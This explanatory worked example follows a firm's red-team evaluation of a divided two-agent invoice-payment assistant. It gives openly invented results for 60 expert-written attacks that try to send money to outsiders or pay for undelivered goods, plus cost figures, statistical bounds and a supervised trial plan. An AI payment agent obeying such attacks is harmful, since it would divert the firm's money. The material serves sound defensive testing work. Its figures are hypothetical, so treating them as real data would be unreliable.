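The firm copies 100 old invoices into a test system with a pretend bank and runs each three times. Someone who knows the design writes 60 attacks, and the firm runs each five times. After the full design fails one of the requirements, the firm adds a rule that escalates any payment without a delivery record. It then tests the new version with 60 new attacks, because it chose the rule after seeing the old ones. All the results here are invented.

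| | Undivided | Divided, no handoff | Full design | With the delivery rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine invoices paid correctly, of 300 runs | 288 | 0 | 273 | 261 |
| Genuine invoices left to the clerk | 0 | 300 | 24 | 39 |
| Genuine invoices paid wrongly | 12 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Attacks that sent money to an outsider, of 300 runs | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks that paid for undelivered goods | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
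| Clerk's minutes per week | 0 | 150 | 24 | 33 |
| Tokens per invoice | 20,000 | 3,000 | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Delay per invoice | 20 seconds | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |

The job needs the reading agent, because without a handoff the acting agent has no information about which invoices have arrived and pays none of them. The delivery rule lowers the share of invoices paid automatically from 91% to 87%, mostly because warehouse staff are sometimes late with their records, but the assistant still meets the target. The extra delay doesn't matter, because payments wait until 5 p.m. anyway.

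At £4 per million tokens, the divided system's model use costs £5.40 a week, compared with £2.40 for the undivided agent. If the clerk's time costs £20 an hour, the protection costs about £730 a year in time and tokens. If the undivided agent faced one attack a year and lost £4,200 in 22% of attacks, it would lose an average of £924 a year. At that rate, the protection is worth its cost even without counting the 12 genuine invoices that the undivided agent paid wrongly.

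Zero successes in 60 different attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.9%, which would be too high for payments to strangers. The firm has better evidence in its rule that the account number always comes from the supplier's record and never from a model. It can test that rule by sending false account numbers to the check, and can have the bank restrict payments from the account to listed suppliers.

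There is less evidence about honest mistakes. No wrong payments on 100 different invoices is compatible with an error rate as high as about 3%, or 47 a year. The manager therefore accepts the assistant for a ten-week trial, during which the clerk approves every payment before it is sent. This adds about half an hour of work a week and provides 300 new invoices. If all of them are right, the highest compatible rate falls to about 1%, and the clerk can go back to checking the afternoon list. The manager also decides in advance that a proposed payment to an unlisted account that gets past the check would end the trial, while paying for delivered paper a week early would only extend it.
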